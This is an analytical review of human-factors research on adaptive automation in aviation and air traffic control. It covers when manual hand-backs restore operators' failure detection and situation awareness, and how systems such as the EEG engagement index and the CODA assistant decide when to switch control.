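Manual work might renew participants' knowledge of the task, because watching the gauges would remind them how the readings normally move and what a malfunction looks like. This knowledge should last for hours at least, since people don't forget in 20 minutes what a gauge in the red zone means. A second hand-back shortly after the first should therefore add little.

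Alternatively, the manual spell might renew alertness by interrupting monotonous monitoring. If so, the gain should fade about as quickly as detection originally declined, within about 20 minutes, and a second hand-back should help about as much as the first. A rest or a change of activity should also work.

That the benefit faded and that the second hand-back worked both fit an explanation based on alertness better than one based on knowledge of the task. Participants knew the task well enough to catch over 75% of malfunctions by hand, so lack of knowledge can hardly explain why they caught only a third under automation.

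But alertness does not easily explain the results at the start of the second session. All the groups were still detecting few failures in its first ten minutes, before anybody had received a hand-back. If they had even a short break between sessions, it did not restore their detection. They were also continuously correcting a cursor and managing fuel, so it is odd to describe them as insufficiently alert.

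A third explanation, which fits both observations, is that people lose the habit of checking. When software handles most malfunctions, the engine gauges rarely show anything that needs action, while the tracking display nearly always does, so people gradually look at the gauges less. During a manual spell, checking the gauges becomes useful again, and the habit lasts for a while after the software resumes. If this explanation is right, detection should improve for tens of minutes after a manual spell, then decline, and improve again after another hand-back. People should also need to practise the same task they will later monitor, whereas almost any activity should help if alertness is the cause.

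Some modelling supports an explanation based on learning. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates a person with a network of simple connected units. In this kind of model, experience changes the strength of the connections. The network reproduces the decline in monitoring under automation and the recovery after control returns to the person, as well as the effects of task complexity and of automation whose reliability varies. This makes learning a plausible cause, but a model built to explain known results can't establish that people work the same way.

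Handing back a different task would help to distinguish habit from alertness. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used a similar arrangement in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, in which tracking switched between manual and automatic while participants watched a separate automated system for failures. But their two experiments compared ways of invoking automation, so they were not designed to isolate how a spell of manual tracking affects later monitoring. Researchers could also count how often people look at the gauges before and after a hand-back. If the habit explanation is right, the number of looks should rise and then fall along with detection.

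The results of the reversed group in the 1998 study are hard to explain with any of these accounts. In the middle phase, those pilots had just done the engine task by hand, their tracking was easy, and altitude hold made it easier still. They should have been very good at catching failures, but they did no better overall than pilots who had received nothing. Perhaps the difficult tracking took so much of their attention during the manual spell that they never fully got back into the engine task. If so, that would be a good reason to hand tasks back in quiet periods. But the early timing of the first hand-back could explain the result just as well.

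### Attempts to repeat the result

In another experiment in Morrison's report, Parasuraman's colleagues varied whether people could refuse a hand-back. Preliminary results again showed that people detected failures better for several ten-minute blocks after the manual spell, and that none of the three versions had a clear advantage. Parasuraman's group later tested workload-matched automation with instrument-rated pilots in a general-aviation simulator and found benefits over automation that didn't adapt.

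The main negative result comes from Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*. Mouloua, who had worked on the 1996 and 1998 experiments, was on the team. Sixty people used either the original task battery or its newer version, on either a cathode-ray screen or a flat one. The four experimental groups took over the monitoring task halfway through, while a control group using the original battery on the cathode-ray screen did not. Taking over the task had no significant effect on monitoring, but the software version did, so the details of the display seem to matter a good deal.

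The 2013 result is some evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but it is compatible with a smaller effect that would still be useful. If each group had about twelve people, and individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a comparison of two groups would detect a 30-point benefit about four times in five and a 15-point benefit less than one time in three.

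Later research on adaptive automation in general also points to smaller benefits. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies published since 2000. Compared with static automation or manual control, adaptive automation improved safety and failure management by an average of about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). This category included detecting critical events, recovering from failures and situation awareness. If the standard deviation is again assumed to be 25 percentage points, detection would improve by seven or eight points, about a quarter of the 1990s result.

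The comparison is loose because many of those studies gave people extra help instead of handing tasks back, and some let people choose when to switch. None of the studies Johnson reviewed measured long-term retention of skills, and only two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, possibly because the automation had handled the critical parts of the task.

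A short spell of manual work probably helps people catch failures for a while. I trust the direction of the effect much more than the doubling, which comes from very small groups.

### From engine gauges to air traffic

All of these hand-back experiments used flight tasks, and the NLR experiments with controllers did not test later failure detection.

Engine monitoring is what Morrison's report calls a stable task, in which the hard part is noticing the event and the response is straightforward. Finding conflicts is closer to a dynamic task, in which the same reading can mean different things at different times and the person has to diagnose it. Two aircraft may look normal on the display and still be due to meet in eight minutes, so looking more often isn't enough unless the controller also works out where both are going.

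This could make manual work more valuable in air traffic control, because searching for conflicts gives controllers a picture of the traffic that habitually glancing at the display would not. But that picture goes out of date as aircraft leave the sector and others arrive. If most of the traffic changes in 20 minutes, much of what a controller learned during a hand-back will be useless by then, even if they remember all of it.

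Failures would also be much rarer than in the laboratory. The experimenters needed the engine software to fail repeatedly so that they could calculate a detection rate for each ten-minute block, which gave participants regular evidence that checking was worthwhile. A controller might use a good conflict detector for months without seeing it miss a conflict. After a ten-minute hand-back, the controller would then find no failures by continuing to check, and the benefit might fade faster than it did in the simulations.

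## Which tasks should be given back, and does situation awareness improve?

The evidence leans towards giving back a task that requires the controller to interpret the traffic, such as searching for conflicts, while software keeps collecting and displaying the data. In a simplified air traffic simulation, people knew most about individual aircraft when software gathered the information for them, but they seemed to understand the traffic a little better during periods of manual work. These awareness results come from only eight people, and none of the experiments directly compared giving back different tasks.

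### The four stages

The engine-gauge experiments automated only one task, so the researchers had no choice about which one to return, but a sector involves many tasks that could be returned. The four stages of a task in Berberian's review come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which proposed them as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. If two aircraft are converging, a radar display can show both (acquisition), a conflict detector can warn that they will pass too close in eight minutes (analysis), an advisory tool can recommend that one of them climb (decision), and a datalink program can send the instruction (action).

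Controllers practise different skills depending on which stage they take back. Taking back the last stage gives them practice in sending instructions, while taking back the second has them work out where both aircraft will be in eight minutes, as they would have to if the conflict detector failed.

### Students at a simplified radar screen

Most early experiments on adaptive automation switched monitoring or tracking tasks between person and machine. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people cope equally well when the switching affects analysis and decisions. The participants were 40 students at North Carolina State University, aged 18 to 28, who were used to computers but new to the task.

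The simulation, called Multitask, is far simpler than controlling a real sector. Aircraft head for an airport in the middle of a radar display and arrive one to two minutes after they appear. The student has to clear each one before it arrives or collides with another. Clearing takes two mouse clicks, followed by waits of about 7 and 23 seconds respectively, and a student can process several aircraft at once. The student doesn't assign altitudes or talk to pilots. Students saw only a small part of the display at a time, through a window they moved with a keypad, so they also had to search for the aircraft.

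The researchers divided the students into five groups of eight. One group always worked manually, and each of the others got intermittent help with a single stage:

- For acquisition, the computer moved the window around the display and could lock on to an aircraft.
- For analysis, a table listed every aircraft with its speed, direction and distance, and showed whether it might collide.
- For decisions, a similar table ranked the aircraft by urgency and left out the speeds, distances and collision warnings.
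- For action, one click did the work of two.

The switching depended on how well the student monitored a gauge on a second screen, bringing its pointer back whenever it drifted out of a safe range. The researchers took a poor score on this task as a sign that the radar task was too demanding. If g is the share of drifts a student dealt with, and m and s are that student's average and standard deviation in practice, help started when g < m − s and ended when g > m + s. A student who averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points would get help after falling below 60% and lose it after rising above 80%. An experimenter made each switch by discreetly pressing a key, without warning the student. Manual control returned when a student was coping well, not when traffic became light, since there were always five or six aircraft on the display.

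Each student worked two 20-minute trials and had help for about a quarter of the time on average. While help was on, students whose action stage was automated tended to clear the largest share of aircraft, but the differences between groups fell short of the usual standard of significance (p < .1). Gauge scores differed more clearly, and were higher when the computer helped with acquisition or action than when it helped with analysis. The analysis table seems to have held students' attention, so the aid added to their work.

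Students in the analysis group scored worse on the gauge with help than without it. This caused a problem because the switching rule relied on help freeing students to do better on the gauge. Once the table appeared, a student was therefore less likely to reach the score needed to get manual control back. This group had significantly fewer switches than the action group.

### Did help improve the manual periods?

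In the manual minutes of the second trial, the action group cleared a significantly larger share of aircraft than the students who never had help. The other adaptive groups also tended to do better than those students. Kaber and colleagues took this as a sign that automating the action stage had improved the students' manual work.

The switching rule could also explain the adaptive groups' better results. The computer took over the task when a student did badly on the gauge and gave it back when the student did well. The adaptive groups' average for manual minutes therefore left out many of their worst spells, while the average for the group that never got help included every bad minute. The adaptive groups would have looked better even if the help had no lasting effect. Switching at fixed times would have avoided this bias.

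After trying out the simulation on a few people, the researchers also varied the number of aircraft to keep the workload similar, showing five at a time with acquisition or action automation and six with analysis or decision automation. Six aircraft may have been harder even with the better tables, so it is difficult to attribute differences between the groups to the stage of automation alone.

Another possibility is that the automated help left fewer aircraft waiting. A student who resumes manual control with a nearly clear screen has an easier first minute than one with a backlog, regardless of what either has learned. In Multitask, that advantage would last only a minute or two. In a real sector, an early decision could affect traffic for longer, so an experiment there should separate the effects of orderly traffic from those of a well-informed controller.

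### Stopping the traffic to ask questions

The 2002 experiment did not measure situation awareness, but Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) did in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*. They used a more realistic version of Multitask with two airports, each with two runways. Participants could slow an aircraft, hold it, or send it to a different runway or airport. Eight people, whom the paper does not describe as controllers, each completed two half-hour simulations with each of the four kinds of automation and two with none. Gauge scores again controlled the switching.

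The researchers measured awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. They froze the simulation at three random moments in each run, blanked the displays and asked nine questions, three each on perception, understanding and projection. They scored the answers for accuracy against the actual state of the simulation.

*Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing* (Kaber, Perry and colleagues, 2006), which appears to describe the same main experiment, reports that an earlier pilot study with eight other people found no significant differences in awareness between the kinds of automation. For the main experiment, the researchers changed the measure. They marked the positions of the three most relevant aircraft, starting with any in conflict, and asked only about those. They had a good reason, because Hauss and Eyferth had found that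 people working with a realistic simulation remembered relevant details better than irrelevant ones. But because they revised the measure after a null result, the positive result needs repeating with new participants.

The table shows the main findings. "Landed" means that the aircraft arrived safely, and the comparisons are with other kinds of automation.

| Stage automated | Help given | While help was on | In the manual periods |
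|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A rotating line briefly revealed each aircraft's route, speed and destination | More landed than with analysis help | More landed than with decision or action help |
| Analysing it | A table listed the aircraft and marked those in conflict | Fewest landed | More landed than with decision or action help |
| Deciding | The computer recommended a solution to each conflict | More conflicts than with analysis help | Fewer landed, but gauge scores suggested lower workload than with acquisition or action help |
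| Acting | A simulated tower took over aircraft near the airports | Better gauge scores than with analysis or decision help | Fewer landed |

Perception was significantly better with acquisition automation than with any other kind or with manual control throughout (p = .005 for the overall effect). Total awareness was also higher with acquisition automation than with action automation. The gain in perception is unsurprising, because the rotating line displayed facts that participants otherwise had to request one aircraft at a time. It shows that people know more about the traffic when they have a useful display, and it does not support making them do the work themselves. If anything, it is a reason to keep information gathering automated.

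The result closest to supporting hand-backs was that participants in the adaptive runs understood the traffic better during manual periods than during automated ones, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .062). Perception and projection did not differ significantly. Controllers need projection to foresee conflicts, so this is thin support for the idea that manual work restores their picture of the traffic. The manual periods also came when participants were coping well, which by itself could have improved their answers.

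These p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Eight people each completed ten runs with three freezes per run, giving 240 sets of answers. The published degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated these as separate observations after allowing for differences in people's average scores. But some people may also benefit from a particular aid much more than others, so results from only eight participants describe those people better than they predict how a new group would do.

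Another weakness of the landing figures is that they may reflect how long each period lasted. Perry and colleagues suggest that many aircraft landed while decision help was on because those automated periods were longer. If so, fewer aircraft would have landed in the shorter manual periods even if participants worked just as well. Longer automated periods could also account for some of the extra conflicts. Landings and conflicts per minute would be much easier to interpret.

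Both experiments indicate that a screen full of advice can take attention away from other work. Their results differ for manual work after action automation, which looked best in 2002 and poor in 2005. This may be because "action" covered two very different things. The 2002 version saved a click, while the 2005 version removed whole flights from the participant's responsibility once they came within 20 nautical miles of the centre of the display. A participant who then got manual control back might suddenly have had to deal with several aircraft close to landing that the tower had been handling.

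*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) reports another Multitask experiment, in which 40 novices did better on the air traffic task during acquisition automation than during decision automation. Help with gathering information therefore has the most consistent record in these simulations. None of the three experiments measured whether people noticed when the software made a mistake.

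### Level of automation or time by hand?

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both what the software did and how long it did it. Participants did a control task while monitoring a gauge. They alternated between manual control and a low, intermediate or high level of automation, which was on for 20, 40 or 60% of the time. The researchers also tested manual control throughout and full automation throughout. The switches followed a timetable, so the results weren't biased by returning the task only when people were doing well.

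The level of automation had the main influence on performance and situation awareness. Low-level automation produced the best performance. Intermediate levels produced better awareness, but not better performance or lower workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected how hard people found the task and how well they monitored the gauge. With more automation time, people had more attention to spare and monitored better.

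*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that seems to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants and found that the best-performing level was "batch processing", in which the person plans and chooses and the computer carries out the choices. Batch processing did not perform best under continuous automation, the schedule that was best overall. A designer therefore can't pick the best level and the best schedule separately and expect the benefits to add up.

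This suggests that handing tasks back for longer periods may be a poor way to improve awareness. In the experiment, longer manual periods left people with less attention for the gauge and had little effect on what they knew about the main task. Changing which parts of the task the software did had a larger effect. The experiment did not test whether people caught failures better after a manual period, which is the benefit the engine-monitoring studies found.

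The results also conflict with the later awareness study. According to Perry and colleagues, Kaber and Endsley found better awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring and carrying out actions. In 2005, awareness was best when the computer helped gather information. But each of Kaber and Endsley's levels automated several functions at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of automating any one of them. Their "monitoring" help may also have had little in common with a line that reveals routes and destinations.

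### Fixed automation

Experiments with fixed automation can show which kinds of automation leave people worst prepared for a failure, though not whether handing tasks back works. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, 72 participants controlled simulated traffic with a collision detection system that automated one of the four stages. When the system was unreliable, people with help at the later stages took significantly longer to detect an upcoming collision than people with help only in acquiring information. A statistical analysis linked the delay to poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations.

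Two older studies that Kaber and colleagues cite also favour giving people information rather than answers. Crocoll and Coury (1990) found that people coped better with unreliable automation when it gave them information than when it recommended decisions. Laois and Giannacourou (1995) surveyed expert controllers, who wanted automation for collecting data and communicating but not for projecting conflicts or advising on clearances. In their simulation, performance also suffered when those last two functions were automated, especially at high levels. The controllers' expertise gives their preferences some weight, but those preferences don't prove what works.

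Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined earlier experiments and found a similar trade-off more widely. According to Johnson, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but harmed situation awareness and recovery from failures. These findings suggest that permanently automating analysis and decisions carries the most risk. They do not settle whether occasional ten-minute periods of manual work would remove that risk.

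### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of adaptive automation add less than you might expect from the number of publications. Bernabei and Costantino (2024), in *Adaptive Automation*, examined 181 documents from several industries. They found that many experiments used simulations and that the tests were often too specific to generalize to other settings. Their review focused mainly on manufacturing, where they reported that situation awareness under adaptive automation had not been evaluated. They did not calculate an average effect on awareness or failure detection.

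Aviation has a longer history with the idea, but recent experiments are scarce there too. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, covers the previous decade. Of the 133 articles left after screening, only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the rest were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers. Vogl and colleagues recommend returning control to pilots periodically to keep them engaged. They base this judgement on a mixed set of studies and do not estimate how much awareness a pilot would gain.

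In a 2025 meta-analysis, Johnson concluded that well-designed adaptive automation maintained or improved situation awareness compared with static automation. But the modest average gain described earlier combines awareness with failure handling, so it can't show how large the effect on awareness is or whether better awareness was the reason people handled failures better.

### A flight, a function or the final approval

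Suppose five aircraft remain in a sector and the software has been finding conflicts, choosing solutions and sending clearances. The designer could give the controller full responsibility for two of the flights, the task of finding conflicts among all five, or only the final approval of the software's solutions. The designer could also return several tasks together, as the European project MINIMA did with professional controllers.

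Final approval is the easiest task to hand back and probably the least useful. The software still predicts conflicts and proposes solutions, so the controller can accept one without working out where any aircraft is going. A controller who conscientiously checked each prediction would be doing most of the conflict search anyway. In light traffic there may also be nothing to approve for 20 minutes, which leaves the controller as idle as before. The decision aid in the 2005 experiment was similar in that people had to carry out its recommendations themselves. Perry and colleagues suspected that participants waited for the aid to warn them of a conflict before thinking about what to do. No experiment covered here tested handing back final approval. It could still help catch individual bad instructions.

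Returning a whole flight gives the controller a complete control loop, which fits the theory of staying in the loop better than either of the other options. But conflicts involve pairs of aircraft, and n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five aircraft make ten. If the controller has two of the five, one pair belongs to the controller, three belong to the software, and six are mixed. In each mixed pair, the controller and the software need each other's plans and an agreement on which of them will move an aircraft if there is a conflict. The controller is therefore involved in seven of the ten pairs while in charge of only two flights.

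The closest evidence on handing over whole flights comes from the automated tower in 2005, and it is discouraging. Total awareness was lower than with help acquiring information, and fewer aircraft landed in the manual periods. But those flights were handed over because they had come near an airport, which left little time to learn about them. Handing over a flight as it entered the sector might work much better. Responsibility for a whole flight would also be clearer than responsibility for one stage of every flight.

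Returning the conflict search has the best support. Controllers have to look at the whole sector, so they have something to do even when no conflict exists. This task also most resembles the one in the engine-monitoring experiments, in which people took back a complete monitoring function and later caught more failures. The Multitask results suggest that removing analysis help need not add much work, since students did worse on the gauge with the analysis table than without it. The system should hide only the predicted conflicts and keep the aircraft data on the display, because software helped awareness most when it gathered information.

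Light traffic limits the benefit, because five aircraft make only 10 pairs to compare, while fifteen make 105. Comparing so few pairs may be too little practice to help when traffic builds up again. The experiments with engine gauges don't show whether it is, because the gauge task did not shrink in the same way.

Searching for conflicts also relies on some of the things people do worst. The National Research Council lists spotting rare, unexpected events and projecting complex flight paths among controllers' weaknesses, but says controllers can be very effective at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view. This is a reason to return the choice of solution along with the search, so that controllers also do something they are good at while practising a skill they are weak at. It is also a reason to keep the conflict detector running in the background to catch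 conflicts they miss.

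## How does the system decide when to switch?

The simplest trigger for handing tasks back is the number of aircraft. Other triggers use the controller's performance, signals from the controller's body, or a traffic forecast. Most triggers can detect when a controller is too busy, but detecting when one needs more to do is harder. The published rules also conflict on how to treat a drowsy controller in light traffic. A rule based on brain signals, which NASA researchers developed in the 1990s, would return work to that controller, while a formula that the European CODA project published in June 2026 would take work away.

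### Traffic counts and events

Traffic is easy to measure because the control system already tracks every aircraft in the sector. Hilburn's 1997 experiment switched its aid according to traffic. A similar rule might return the search for conflicts to the controller whenever six or fewer aircraft remain. The count changes as soon as an aircraft enters or leaves, with almost no delay. Controllers can also anticipate a switch because they see the same traffic.

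However, a count measures only the demand on the controller. Bailey and colleagues note that triggers tied to events don't account for how the operator is doing. Counts have the same limitation, since the number is the same whether the controller is rested or tired. The pattern of the traffic matters too, because twelve aircraft on parallel routes can need less thought than six that converge. For warships, de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, propose using both the number of objects on the display and their character, which indicates how complex the situation is.

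Even a measure of complexity may reveal little about how busy a person feels. In *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment at Delft that measured complexity as the share of possible heading and speed changes that would create a conflict. This share explained only about 10% of the variation in participants' workload ratings. All the runs used the same traffic scenario, so complexity had little room to vary, and the measure might do better over a whole day.

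An event trigger responds to a more specific problem. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design, the machine intervenes if a ship's crew has not identified a contact by the time it comes within a set distance. They call this local aiding, while global aiding helps a person who has too much to do overall. An air traffic sector could use both. If nobody has dealt with a conflict that is two minutes away, the controller needs help with those two aircraft, even when traffic is light.

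Events are less useful as triggers for handing tasks back to controllers, because few happen in a quiet sector. A timetable would work there, as in the 1996 experiment, which handed back the engine gauges at a fixed time.

### Measured performance

A performance trigger acts when the person's performance falls below some standard. It can detect trouble from any cause, but only after the trouble has begun. It can act even later if people try harder as the work gets harder, because their performance may not drop until they can't try any harder. Researchers get around this by adding a less important task, on which performance drops first. The gauge in the Multitask experiments served this purpose. De Greef and Arciszewski consider an artificial task like this unworkable in a real job.

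In light traffic, the system may have nothing to measure. Bailey and colleagues point out that people in complex jobs can think hard while doing very little that a computer could record. A controller with four well-separated aircraft might not touch anything for ten minutes, whether watching closely or drowsy.

De Greef and Arciszewski suggest having the person and the machine assess the same situation separately, so that the system can look for differences. After a hand-back, the software could keep predicting conflicts in the background and compare its list with the controller's. The controller would then have the extra work of marking each conflict on the screen.

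In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) tested how many of a person's tasks the trigger should monitor. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between set levels while resetting gauges and clicking on bars that turned red. In some conditions the computer took over the gauges only when the water levels went out of range, and in others it also did so when the student clicked slowly or missed a gauge.

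With the broader trigger, 94% of critical gauge readings were reset, compared with 86% with the narrower one. But the broader trigger also kept the gauges automated for about twice as long, which may explain the better result. A trigger that activates more easily provides more automation, so differences between triggers are often partly due to the amount of automation.

### Counting bad decisions

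IJtsma and colleagues at Delft wanted a trigger that would act before workload rose. Controllers create some of their own work, because turning an aircraft away from one conflict can put it on course for another. In an earlier study, participants created at least one new conflict in 120 of 400 simulation runs. They therefore based the trigger on how each instruction affected the traffic.

The system treated two aircraft as a conflicting pair if they were due to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. An instruction that increased the number of these pairs counted as a bad decision. Help started after one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the condition, and lasted 30 seconds. During that time the software suggested new headings. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion before the software carried it out.

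The participants were eighteen Delft students and staff members who had some experience of air traffic control from courses or earlier experiments. They steered the traffic only by changing headings, in 15-minute runs at double speed. This appears to be the Delft experiment described earlier, in which frustration rose with the amount of intervention.

The most sensitive trigger, which provided help after a single bad decision, gave the safest traffic. The median run with this trigger had no short-term conflict alerts, compared with two in each of the other conditions, including the one without help. It also had fewer conflicts and fewer heading changes than manual control. (One sentence in the paper attributes the fewest conflicts to "higher thresholds", but the statistical tests and the conclusions show that this should read "lower thresholds".) The total number of actions did not fall,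 because accepting and rejecting suggestions offset the actions participants had saved.

When the system waited for three bad decisions before helping, it made little difference to safety. The number of alerts was about the same as with no help, presumably because most of the harm had occurred before the help began. Acceptance ratings tended to be higher for this setting, but the differences between the three settings could easily have been due to chance.

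Much of the frustration came from suggestions that interfered with participants' own plans. Some participants were thinking two or three instructions ahead, and the software had no information about those plans. An instruction that creates a conflict now may be the first half of a good solution, but the trigger would register it as a mistake. Participants sometimes found themselves resisting the software's solution even when it was better.

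The experiment supports using a sensitive trigger to add help. It does not show that decision quality is a better trigger than traffic, because no condition gave the same amount of help at other times. The method is also unsuitable for detecting underload, because decision quality can't be measured when a controller has no decisions to make.

### Signals from the body

Physiological triggers avoid this problem because they work even when the controller isn't doing anything visible. Sensors can record heart, eye or brain activity continuously, so they might distinguish a controller who is watching four aircraft closely from one who is nodding off.

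De Greef and Arciszewski explain that physiological measurements show a person's state with a delay, because the body reacts after workload has risen. They add that signs of high workload need not mean poor performance, because the person may be making an extra effort and coping well.

One signal can also have several causes. Lower heart rate variability indicated higher workload in the NLR experiments, but *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) cites research that also found it in people with mental fatigue. A system that relied on heart rate variability alone might therefore confuse an overloaded controller with a tired one, who may need something different.

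How well a trigger works can also depend on how much of the work the system then transfers. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared performance and heart rate triggers, each with complete or partial transfer. The heart rate trigger with partial transfer led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another.

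### The engagement index

The best-known physiological trigger uses an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) tested several formulas for how engaged a person is in a task. The best was

E = β / (α + θ),

where each letter is the strength of the signal in one frequency band. In later work with the same index, theta ran from 4 to 8 hertz, alpha from 8 to 13 and beta from 13 to 22. Beta activity tends to increase with arousal, while more theta often goes with poor attention.

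If beta makes up 20% of the signal, alpha 30% and theta 20%, the index is 0.20 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.40. It drops to 0.25 if the person gets drowsy and the shares change to 15%, 35% and 25%.

Pope and colleagues used the index to switch a task between the person and the computer. When engagement fell, the system returned the task to manual control, on the assumption that doing it would wake the person up. When engagement rose, the computer took over. This is negative feedback, because each correction opposes the latest change in engagement. With positive feedback, the system would instead automate the task when engagement fell. The person would then have even less to do, so engagement would fall further, leaving a drowsy person watching the automation indefinitely.

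The researchers chose between formulas by comparing how each behaved under negative and positive feedback. With a good index, the task should switch back and forth steadily under negative feedback and get stuck in one mode under positive feedback. The beta formula came closest to this pattern. The test shows that the index responds to whether a person is doing the task or watching it, but it does not show that someone with a high index would notice a failure. The study had only six participants.

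Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students who had to correct a drifting cursor. Again, the beta formula was the only one of three that consistently produced more switches under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Tracking error was also about 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07 against 12.03), although this result came from only 18 of the students and did not depend on which formula drove the loop. Positive feedback is designed to make the wrong switch, so an 8% advantage over it doesn't establish an advantage over ordinary automation.

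Freeman averaged the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds. After a sudden loss of attention, this average takes about 20 seconds to show half the drop. That is fast enough for a controller who is slowly getting bored, but too slow for one who is distracted just as a conflict develops.

Bailey and colleagues ran a stricter test with 40 students. Half had their tracking task switched according to their own EEG. Each of the others received a partner's schedule of switches, regardless of their own brain activity. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but students prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own signals controlled the switching. Overall, timing the switches to suit each person seems to matter less than one would expect.

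In all three studies, the system switched a tracking task between the person and the automation, and people can pick up a tracking task in a second or two. But a controller who takes back the search for conflicts first has to work out where every aircraft is going. A system that switched every minute would keep interrupting the controller before they had finished doing so.

### Thresholds and waiting times

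Any trigger can make a system switch back and forth too often. If the system takes over the search for conflicts when the count passes six aircraft, and the count keeps moving between six and seven, the controller will keep losing and regaining the task. One standard remedy is to use separate thresholds for rising and falling values, such as automating the search at nine aircraft and handing it back at five. Engineers call the gap between them hysteresis. The other is a minimum dwell time, where a value must stay past the threshold for a while before the system switches.

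In a second experiment, Montgomery compared an immediate trigger with one that waited until performance had kept declining for two more screen updates. The 18 students scored more points with the delay (1,577 against 1,377) and relied less on automation. Part of this gain came from the scoring, because students earned points for gauges they reset themselves but none for gauges the computer reset. They caught slightly fewer critical gauge readings with the delay (91.5% against 93.1%).

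A delay before switching makes the system more stable but somewhat less helpful. A long delay is fairly safe when the system hands tasks back, but the controller then gets none back during a lull shorter than the delay.

### The CODA rule

Bonelli (2026), in *Human Machine Performance Envelope*, describes CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) as a predictive system that assesses the traffic, the controller's tasks and the controller's mental state, now and in the near future. Veyrié and colleagues have published its full switching rule, except for the threshold and waiting-time values.

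The CODA assistant has three modes. In Manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over tasks and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes them over unless the controller objects. It handles only routine jobs, such as changing transponder codes or preparing a transfer to the next sector. The controller always searches for conflicts.

Three indices determine the mode: traffic (T), task load (L) and mental state (M). Each has a score of 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, once for the present and once for the near future. For each index X, the system calculates

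S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p,

where X_c is the current score, X_p is the predicted one, and the two weights add up to 1. The overall score S is the highest of S_T, S_L and S_M, so one high index is enough to call for help. The system moves up or down a mode when S has been past the relevant threshold for long enough. It can enter Proactive-Strong only if the reading of the controller's mental state is reliable.

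In this example, both weights are 0.5, and the thresholds and times are illustrative. Proactive-Light starts when S reaches 2 and ends when it falls to 1. Proactive-Strong starts at 3 and ends at 2. The system waits two minutes before moving up and five before moving down.

| Time | T now, predicted | L now, predicted | M now, predicted | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | Manual |
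| 14:05 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | Proactive-Light from 14:07 |
| 14:15 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | Proactive-Strong from 14:17 |
| 14:30 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2.5 | No change |
| 14:35 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | Proactive-Light from 14:40 |
| 14:45 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | Manual from 14:50 |

At 14:05 the sector is still quiet, but the predicted rush raises S to 2, so the assistant starts offering help eight minutes before the heavy traffic arrives. At 14:30 S is 2.5, which is too low to start Proactive-Strong but high enough to continue it, because starting and continuing have separate thresholds.

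With equal weights, S can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. A gap between two thresholds has an effect only if one of these values lies inside it. If Proactive-Light started at 2 and ended at 1.5, a single change in the traffic forecast from high to medium could lower S from 2 to 1.5, and only the waiting times would prevent flicker.

A predictive trigger starts helping before a forecast rush, so it takes work from the controller during a lull, when they could have been working by hand. If the rush never comes, they lose that work for no reason. This matters less for CODA than it would for a system that took over the search for conflicts, because CODA takes over routine jobs, which leaves the controller more time to study the traffic. The two controllers who reviewed the final prototype asked to see changes of mode about five minutes ahead and thought three minutes uncomfortably short.

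The paper's handling of unreliable sensors is less convincing. If the mental-state reading fails, the published conditions move the system down from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, and from Proactive-Light to Manual. A loose electrode could therefore return routine tasks to the controller in the middle of a rush. Another passage in the paper lets the system stay in Proactive-Light, which seems safer.

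### A drowsy controller in quiet traffic

Suppose it is three in the morning, with four aircraft in the sector and no more expected soon. Traffic and task load are both 1, now and in the forecast. The controller is drowsy, and the sensors show this reliably. In the CODA rule, M measures the need for support, so a poor mental state gets a high score. If M is 3 now and 3 in the forecast, then

S = max(1, 1, 3) = 3.

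When a controller with almost nothing to do becomes drowsy, the assistant moves to Proactive-Light and then to Proactive-Strong, taking over routine tasks. The engagement loop would instead return work to the controller.

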